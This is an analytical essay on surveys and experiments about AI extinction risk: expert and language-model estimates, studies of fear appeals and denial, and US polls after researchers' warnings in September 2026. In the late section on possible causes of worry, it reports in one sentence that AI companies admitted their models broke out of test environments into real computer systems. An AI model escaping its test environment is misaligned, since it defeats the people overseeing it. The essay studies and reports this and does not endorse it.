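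In February 2026, before a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The group's high estimates are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because someone who put the risk at 0.1% would be unlikely to make a career of reducing it or to be invited.

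The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. That wave asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts' medians follow.

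| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts, thinking about the same number of deaths, gave a figure five times as high for 2100 when they assumed faster progress. This matters for any psychological explanation of disagreement. Suppose two people accept the experts' figures for each case, but one thinks rapid progress 10% likely and the other thinks it 90% likely. Treating slow progress as the only alternative, their overall estimates are

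0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%

They differ more than threefold because of a forecast about technology, and neither needs to be more afraid of death than the other.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates than experts for extinction in the 2022 tournament, but they were more pessimistic here, so any denial among them doesn't extend to the idea that AI will kill people. The public's lower figure could reflect avoidance or a lack of information, and it isn't possible to tell which from a single median.

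It is tempting to put these figures in order of date and conclude that fear of AI is growing.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, before it began | March 2026 | As in 2023, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
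| Expert panel | May to June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |

The rows differ in both the kind of participant and the question asked. The safety leaders might also have said 25% in 2023 if anyone had asked them. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and had to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far less severe than extinction and should be more likely, whereas disempowerment need not kill anyone.

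Even similar surveys of similar people vary. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But in 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two of the same conferences and got a median of 2%, as Grace and colleagues note. Comparing only the 2019 and 2022 figures would suggest a rise from 2% to 5% in three years. Measuring a trend requires asking the same population the same question by the same method, and the published results of that kind on extinction by AI stop in 2023.

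### The same question put to 241 language models

A language model has no death to fear as a person does, so its answers might seem to show what people would say if they were not afraid. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the main 2023 survey question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers and repeated every query five times. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, a likely cause and a short explanation.

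The models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, though it raised the upper end of their intervals.

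Whether researchers' estimates are lower or higher than the models' depends on whether medians or means are compared. The researchers' median is half the models', which someone who believes that researchers are in denial could take as evidence that fear of death cuts human estimates in half. But the researchers' mean was 16.2%, so by the same reasoning, a comparison of means would imply that fear raises estimates by more than half. The comparisons conflict because the models agree with each other more than the researchers do. As Kauk suggests, the models' answer may be something like an average of what people have written, and an average is usually above the median when a minority of people give very high figures.

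A control group should also differ from the treated group only in the treatment, but language models learned to write about extinction from people who knew they would die. If fear leads those people to play down the danger, the models will have learned to play it down too. The models may also have learned from the surveys themselves, since about 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk warns that their answers probably echo published estimates and the choices developers made when training them to behave well. People who worry about AI may also write about it more than others do, which would raise the models' figure for reasons unrelated to fear of death.

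The answer format also differed. The researchers typed a percentage, while the models had to give a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as they needed, and an interval. This difference alone could account for a gap between 5% and 10%, given how far the public's estimates moved when the tournament's organisers changed the format.

Kauk proposes testing whether models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of their training data. That would show how much the models rely on the surveys, but it would not remove the influence of fear, because people would still have written the rest of the training text.

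## How people's views change after they read or hear extinction warnings

Researchers can test for denial more directly than a one-time survey can by giving people a frightening message and questioning them straight afterwards. If extinction warnings trigger conscious denial, people who have just read one should rate the danger lower than people who have not, or lose interest in the subject. Studies so far have mostly found the opposite, at least in the first few minutes.

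### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They tested the "distraction hypothesis", the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in a single newspaper style so that the groups would differ only in content.

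The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had another 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants in the first experiment rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The catastrophe headlines raised the average rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25 points on the same scale and 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the ten-point result was not significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The three increases are about 7%, 6% and 3% of the whole scale. They are small, but if people had responded to the headlines with denial, the ratings would be expected to fall.

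Hoes and Gilardi realised that their first question might mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years, which corresponds to P, and its impact if it happened, which is closer to V. The article's main text reports how the catastrophe headlines affected these two ratings only for present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower and their likelihood 0.36 points higher. Neither change was significant after the correction, though the first came close, and the third experiment found almost no change in either. The headlines therefore did not consistently distract people from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that funding and regulators' attention could shift even if the public's concern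 does not.

The experiments provide only indirect evidence about denial, because an average can hide a minority who react differently. A rise of 0.28 points could mean that 38% of readers moved up one point while 10%, perhaps in denial, moved down one.

The impact ratings are more relevant to psychic numbing. Participants in the third experiment thought existential risks were less likely than present harms but rated their impact about the same. This looks like scope insensitivity. Separate evaluation cannot explain it, because each person rated every statement and could have rated a catastrophe as worse than biased software. However, people may have given high ratings to everything that sounded serious.

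### Frightening and hopeful articles

A smaller experiment gives a better view of the minority who might be in denial. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a master's project at Oxford with 1,200 American participants. Three randomly assigned groups each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI, and a fourth served as a control. One article described only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

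The frightening article raised risk ratings and probability estimates the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. The share of the frightening article's readers who chose the lowest rating, "extremely low", was a third of the control group's. This suggests that no substantial minority reacted with denial, which should have made that rating more common even while the average rose. The share who chose the highest rating rose from 2% to 9%.

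Readers of the frightening article did not report turning away from the subject either. Like readers of the hopeful article, they were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to someone about the risks in the next six months. The effects were small, and the study did not check whether anyone did these things. Participants found the frightening article less credible, which could be a sign of defensiveness, but an article that mentions only dangers may seem less credible to a calm reader too. The study used only one article for each emotion, so other differences in the writing could also have contributed to the results. Johanna warns that the project tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

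In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable victims raised it more than those built around statistics. If vividness set off denial, the more vivid stories should have had weaker effects. However, the stories were about harm from AI in general, and a story about one victim may not make readers think about their own death.

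### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a more intensive exposure than that of most participants in online experiments, who spend a few minutes on a text they didn't choose. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees answered the same survey questions on their phones before and after the event.

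Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. These figures are the midpoints of two answer ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, and the jump between them overstates the change. Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

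The results varied with how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the 15 newcomers lowered their estimates, which counts against denial as a common first reaction. But the group is too small to show that denial is rare. Even if 18% of all such newcomers lowered their estimates, about one in twenty groups of 15 would include nobody who did. Two of the experts (20%) lowered theirs. They may have been convinced by counterarguments that Kestin had also raised, for example that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

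The familiarity question appeared only in the second survey, after the talk, so it has the same kind of problem as the afterlife questions in Scott's study. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might say they had previously known only "a little", while someone who heard nothing new might choose "a great deal". Part of the pattern in the table could therefore arise because the talk changed how much people thought they had known.

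Self-selection is a more serious problem. People who cannot bear to think about extinction are unlikely to attend a talk with that title. Before the talk, 93% of the matched respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The audience therefore probably included few of the people the theory of denial is meant to explain.

Another 40 people completed only the first survey. Some may have disliked the talk and left. In the worst case, if all 40 had lowered their estimates, 46 people would have moved down and 29 up. But 24 people completed only the second survey, which suggests that many missed a survey for ordinary reasons, such as arriving late.

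The study had no control group. Outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds in an hour, but being asked the same question twice can prompt people to reconsider. A useful control group would answer the same questions before and after a talk on another aspect of AI.

Respondents may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The survey was anonymous, which reduces this pressure, but a person who has listened to a confident speaker for an hour may give a higher number even in private. None of the experts raised their estimates, which is slight evidence against pressure as the whole explanation, but newcomers may have been more willing to defer. A survey of the same people a month later by an unrelated polling company could help separate deference from lasting belief.

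### After the survey

A woman might read five headlines about extinction, raise her estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%, sleep badly that night, and hide posts about AI on her phone the next morning. The survey would record her higher estimate but not her avoidance. The higher estimate is even a reason to expect avoidance, because someone who thinks the danger is unlikely has little reason to avoid the subject.

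Online experiments also make avoidance difficult. At home, readers can scroll past a disturbing headline, but paid participants have agreed to read the text and answer questions about it. The Harvard audience had chosen to come. Both methods are therefore poor at detecting people who would never have read the message.

The studies of extinction warnings mainly measured changes within a single session. In early 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reported a study of 500 American and Dutch people who each read or watched one news item about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group and did not investigate how long the rise lasted. One of its measures counted both lowered and unchanged estimates as "no effect". As a reader pointed out, this hides negative reactions, which a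 test for denial needs to count. The average does include lowered estimates, so it could have risen even if some people's estimates fell.

The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Less of the effect lasted in an experiment on other topics, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Conversations with an AI system initially moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but by only 1.9 points at a later follow-up. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In a related experiment on charitable giving, they could not detect an effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

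If half of the Observatory's 6.8-point rise persisted, people would still be 3.4 points above their original estimates. If it faded as much as the AI system's effect did, they would be only about 1 point above. People also forget arguments about subjects that don't frighten them, so neither result would establish avoidance. Evidence for avoidance would have to show that the effects of death warnings fade faster than those of other messages that were equally persuasive at first.

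### Lessons from health campaigns

Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to make people act, since the 1950s. Most are about health risks, such as those of smoking or unprotected sex. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) summarises a leading theory of how they work, the extended parallel process model. According to the model, frightened people try to control the danger if they see an effective response, for example by getting vaccinated. If they see none, they try to control the fear instead, by avoiding the message or playing down the threat.

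The model can explain denial without terror management theory, and it also predicts when denial should occur. A warning that AI will kill everyone is frightening, and most listeners have no obvious way to prevent extinction. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, people thought governments could do much more about extinction than ordinary citizens could.

Fear appeals do not generally backfire. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found that the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average effect of d = 0.29. The effect was 0.43 when messages included a statement that the recommended action would work or that the listener could do it, and 0.21 when they included neither. Leaving out such statements therefore seems to weaken a warning without reversing its effect. In the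 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones.

Fear appeals had a larger effect when they said that the recommended action works, but telling people they were able to do it made no clear difference. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons and separated these two claims, which earlier researchers had often grouped together. A leaflet makes the first claim when it states that a vaccine prevents tetanus, and the second when it explains how easy it is to book an appointment. Messages with the first claim had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages without it. For the second claim, the effects were 0.29 with it and 0.31 without. Only one study had varied the two claims independently, so the second may help in ways this comparison could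 not detect.

For AI, this suggests explaining why a law or treaty would reduce the danger, not just telling people that it is easy to write to a politician. Johanna's experiment offers some evidence for this. Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation the most, apparently in part because they thought it would be more effective, though their support was not significantly higher than that of other readers. The frightening article had a clearer effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, which it made more popular than the other articles did.

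An older review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), is less reassuring about warnings without solutions. It found the most defensive responses when a strong fear appeal gave people little reason to think they could deal with the danger. This is consistent with the positive average effects, since some people can become defensive while more are persuaded.

Warnings about AI may also achieve less than health research suggests. A smoker can protect their own lungs by quitting, but no individual can protect themselves from extinction. The closest category in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis is messages about the environment and society, which had an effect size of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only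 one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

### Messages that mention death

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested predictions from terror management theory. In 89 of their samples, the message used the word "death". The theory predicts that such messages work better after a delay, because people at first fend off conscious thoughts of dying.

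| When researchers measured the result | Message mentioned death | Message did not |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124 samples) |
| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.02 (18 samples) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14 samples) | 0.46 (13 samples) |

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the prediction. However, they treated two results as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a stricter rule than the usual test. On the same day, the intervals were 0.04 to 0.27 with death and 0.25 to 0.44 without it, which implies standard errors of about 0.059 and 0.048. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

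(0.34 − 0.16) / √(0.059² + 0.048²) ≈ 2.4

This is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so messages that mentioned death had a weaker immediate effect. This is some of the best available evidence for a defensive reaction, and it comes from ordinary warnings instead of essays about one's own death. It is still weak evidence, because this comparison was picked from several in the table after the results were known, and because the messages also differed in subject and recommended action. The change over time is only suggestive, since messages that did not mention death also had a larger effect after two weeks than on the same day.

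Tannenbaum and colleagues also analyzed messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as fast driving for men proud of their driving. The average effect was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, compared with 0.48 for similar requests that did not mention death. The intervals again overlapped, and the 0.48 figure comes from only six samples. If the difference is real, an extinction warning might work less well on an engineer who takes pride in building AI than on someone who has no stake in it. None of the experiments on AI warnings compared these two groups.

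### A test for denial

People can reject a warning for reasons unrelated to death. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes a message that cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Since people in both groups know they will die, distrust of the messengers is a more likely explanation for the difference than fear of death. Participants also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so support for a policy is a poor measure of how likely people think catastrophe is.

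A test for denial therefore needs more specific signs. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described several in 1953. People may avoid thinking about the subject, become aggressive towards the person who warned them, forget the message, lose interest, or play down the threat.

An experiment could look for these signs by warning half of its participants that AI might kill everyone and the other half that it might destroy most people's savings. The two warnings would be equally alarming and credible, and half of each group would also read about a policy that experts expect to work. Everyone would estimate the chance of both outcomes immediately and again two weeks later. At the second session, they would also write down what they remembered and choose an article to read from a list.

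If people forget both warnings at the same rate, the estimates should fall equally. If people are in denial about extinction, the extinction estimates should fall faster, and those who read about extinction should remember less and choose other subjects, especially if the warning offered no solution. If people are numb, they should remember the warning and keep their higher estimates, but rate extinction as little worse than losing their savings and give no more money to prevent it.

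The researchers should also let some participants decline to read the warning, after asking everyone for a risk estimate. If people who decline gave unusually low estimates, they might have been avoiding the subject for years or might find it far-fetched. Asking how upsetting they expected the warning to be would help distinguish between these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail to mobilise the public, but part of the public never reads them. National polls taken after public warnings can at least reach some of these people.

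## The September 2026 warnings: what the public said and did

In September 2026, two researchers at a leading AI company warned the public that their industry might kill everyone. The warnings reached a huge audience, including many people who would never have signed up for a study of such warnings. Several pollsters surveyed Americans over the following weeks.

### The resignation and the reply

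On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon said that researchers could see the danger and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not call the companies' safety work fake.

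Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That makes a publicity motive less plausible, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that it might cut corners later under pressure.

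Within about a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human intentions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the current risks low and limits the 10% to a future without proper safeguards. That condition does not appear in the post as Stanciuc quotes it. Without it, Hubinger's figure is at least double the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023, in answer to a question that had no deadline and also covered permanent disempowerment.

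Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A few days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, and President Trump dismissed the warnings.

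Some academics also dismissed the warnings. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, compares the idea of AI that keeps improving itself with biologists' attempts to build a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the parts, but nobody has made the parts sustain one another. Klainerman thinks AI research is in a similar position, with systems that improve particular components under human direction. This is an argument about P, the probability, so refuting it would require discussing how AI research works rather than how Klainerman feels about death.

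### Concern, risk and likelihood

The first detailed poll came from Politico. The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63% that some outlets rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

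Headlines reported these answers as feelings. Common Dreams (2026) ran *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and Landymore (2026) went further with *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the answers describe the size of a risk, and a person can call a risk significant while feeling nothing about it. According to the claim about psychic numbing, people do exactly this, so a poll of this kind can't show whether they are terrified or numb.

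The 17% who answered "almost certain" are hard to take literally. Hubinger, who works on the problem full-time, alarmed the country by saying "more than 10%". His estimate covered only ten years, while the poll's "could destroy humanity" had no time limit, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some respondents may have meant they were almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, and someone who believes that could also think it probably won't. Others may have chosen the top answer to express strong disapproval of AI.

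Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% is the highest figure of the autumn, partly because the question covers even threats that humanity would easily defeat.

Stated concern also depends on both P and V, the judged badness, so it doesn't reveal a person's risk estimate. A mother who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may be very concerned because her children would die, while a 90-year-old man with no family may be unconcerned even though he thinks extinction is likely.

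The numbers usually fall when pollsters ask what is likely. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, before the warnings, 27% said extinction was likely. In an older YouGov survey, 44% called AI at least "somewhat" likely to wipe out humanity, but respondents rated most of the threats on the list highly. 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. The alien figure suggests that "somewhat likely" probably means something close to "imaginable".

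CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This fear is broader than a fear of extinction, because an AI system that emptied bank accounts on its own would harm people without threatening the species.

### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

The dates and wordings matter because it would be easy to line up the percentages and see a panic.

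| Answer counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| The same | 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| AI likely to cause human extinction (registered voters) | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Published 30 September 2026 | 73% |

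The rise from 27% to 63% in a little over three months compares answers to two different questions. A slightly better comparison is with October 2025, when a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of respondents feared AI would destroy humanity. Politico's 63% is ten points higher, which is more than chance usually produces in national polls. But different companies ran the two polls and asked different questions, and question format can change estimates of extinction risk by far more than ten points.

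Measuring the effect of the warnings requires asking the same question before and after 8 September. Quinnipiac did so on a related subject, asking in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which the university describes as little changed. The warnings therefore did not noticeably worsen people's expectations for daily life, though someone could start to worry about extinction while still expecting AI to be useful until then.

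The effect of an earlier warning is easier to assess because YouGov asked the same question before and after it. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults in November, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned. The statement did not produce a lasting rise in concern, though it may have raised it for a few weeks in June.

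By 2026 concern had risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov probably collected the new answers before Coxon resigned, because its website was still promoting a poll of 28 to 31 August as that week's when the article was online. If so, the September warnings did not cause the rise among liberals.

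Neither fear of death nor psychic numbing easily explains this pattern, because liberals and conservatives both face death and were asked about the same eight billion people. Party loyalty is a simpler explanation. A Republican president was promoting AI as an economic priority, and liberals had more reason than conservatives to distrust whatever he promoted. A defender of terror management theory could reply that loyalty to a president is part of a worldview, and that conservatives were defending theirs, but would need evidence that thoughts of death contributed to that defense.

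The partisan split was modest in the Politico poll, where 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk.

Even a clear rise in worry after 8 September could have had several causes. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. A person who became more worried that month might have been responding to what AI had done, without having heard of Coxon.

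PauseAI attributes the belief that the warnings are a marketing plot to a wish for comfort. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were trying to make their products seem powerful, while about half thought the leaders sincerely believed their own warnings. Even if a wish for comfort explained all of the 26%, it would be a minority reaction. People who gave that answer may also still believe in the danger, since a company can exaggerate for profit and be right by accident. Americans don't seem to need to trust AI leaders to worry about the danger. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about the same share were concerned about human survival.

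### Using it anyway

The public's use of AI seems at odds with these answers. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults how often they had used AI in the past month. Of these, 22% said almost every day, another 16% said many times, and only 16% said they had not used it. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 27% said they had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year before. Many uses are everyday ones. Nearly half of Americans told YouGov they had used AI to look up the answer to a question.

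Commentators often describe the puzzle as people using AI every day while believing it may destroy humanity. Whether the same people do both is a matter of arithmetic. Annenberg reports that 67% used AI at least a few times in the month. If that figure and Politico's 63% both held for the whole population, then at least

63% + 67% − 100% = 30%

of adults would see at least a moderate risk and also use AI fairly regularly. For daily users the sum is 63% + 22% = 85%, which is below 100%, so the two groups need not overlap at all. Every daily user could in principle belong to the 37% who did not report a moderate or greater risk.

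In YouGov's older survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If denial were at work, we would expect the reverse, because people who rely on a chatbot have an extra reason to play down the danger. The result also counts against the idea that daily contact with AI dulls people's feelings about it. However, regular users at that time were early adopters, who may have been younger or followed the news more closely. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other threats, which suggests a difference in temperament or attention that has little to do with AI.

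In a YouGov poll taken before the warnings, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about the chance that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. If money and pride made people in the industry avoid thinking about this risk, their figure should have been lower than the public's.

### What people support and what they do

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Stronger measures were less popular. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's respondents chose a pause over continued development by 48% to 31%, but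 some of those who chose the pause probably wanted only a slowdown, which was not an option.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar views from an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

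There is much less evidence of action that took more effort. The Argument's poll found that few voters make AI a priority. Data centres became an issue in several midterm races, but voters can oppose them because of their electricity use or noise. The picture above Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph can't establish how many people protested nationally, but if 63% of adults had been preparing to resist their own destruction, the crowd would presumably have been much larger.

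### Five explanations for the gap

Psychic numbing is one explanation. People who can't feel the deaths of eight billion will answer a pollster's question correctly and then keep using chatbots. If numbing is at work, concern should barely grow as the harm grows. AP-NORC's results seem to fit, since Americans were about as likely to call protecting workers highly important as keeping AI under human control, even though losing control of AI might kill everyone and losing jobs would not. But people rated each goal separately on a scale that stopped at "extremely important", so those who cared much more about survival couldn't show it. Some may also have taken "human control" to mean something more modest than preventing extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his first concern was losing jobs to self-driving trucks, including his own. Someone who worries most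 about a harm he can picture happening to him may still be horrified by the end of the world when he thinks about it.

People may also believe that nothing they do will matter. This predicts strong support for government action, little change in private behaviour, and more effort when people think an action will work. The first two fit the polls. The mathematics of powerlessness is less simple than it looks, though. Suppose a billion people use AI, their use together creates a 5% chance of extinction, and each is responsible for an equal share. One person who stops lowers the risk by

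0.05 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 20 billion

This is negligible for that person's own survival. But it applies to 8 billion lives, so the expected number of lives saved is 8 billion / 20 billion = 0.4. Someone who counted every life equally should give up a chatbot to save an expected 0.4 lives.

The equal share is the weak point in this calculation. A company may train its next model whether or not one customer leaves, and losing a customer who pays nothing might save it money. Someone who sees this can keep using AI without being inconsistent, even if they feel every death fully. But few people have worked this out. Most probably consider only the effect on themselves and those close to them, so the number of other lives doesn't affect their decision. This is a form of scope insensitivity that doesn't require any loss of feeling.

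Waiting for others is different from feeling powerless, though both often lead to inaction. A woman who is waiting for others will join a march once a million people are marching, while one who feels powerless will still stay at home because she thinks one more marcher changes nothing. If people are waiting for others, they should act once they see others acting, and they should prefer rules that bind everyone over sacrifices they make alone. Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room is a small example of this, and Coxon describes a larger one at AI companies, where each researcher continues because someone else would. Trump used the same reasoning when he objected that a slowdown would give China an advantage. The 86% support for compulsory safety standards also fits this explanation, although people who felt powerless would want the government to step in too.

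Hubinger's position shows how little an outsider can infer from behaviour. He puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and continues to work for a company that builds the technology. An observer who knew only this might call him numb. He may instead believe that the risk would be higher if people like him left, and Stanciuc thinks the companies' staff are in this kind of trap. Coxon saw much the same danger and left. The two men may have felt the same dread but disagreed about whether staying helps.

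Perhaps the poll answers mean very little, because agreeing that AI could destroy humanity takes five seconds and commits people to nothing. If so, agreement should shrink when people have to give something up, shift with the wording, and have little connection with their other choices. The polls show all three. Support falls from 91% for guardrails to 30% for stopping, and the share who see a danger varies from 27% to 73% depending on the question. In The Argument's poll, voters who thought extinction likely were barely more likely than others to make AI a priority. This last result is the hardest to reconcile with the other explanations, because someone who sincerely expected extinction but felt powerless or hesitated to act alone could still name AI as a top issue to a pollster.

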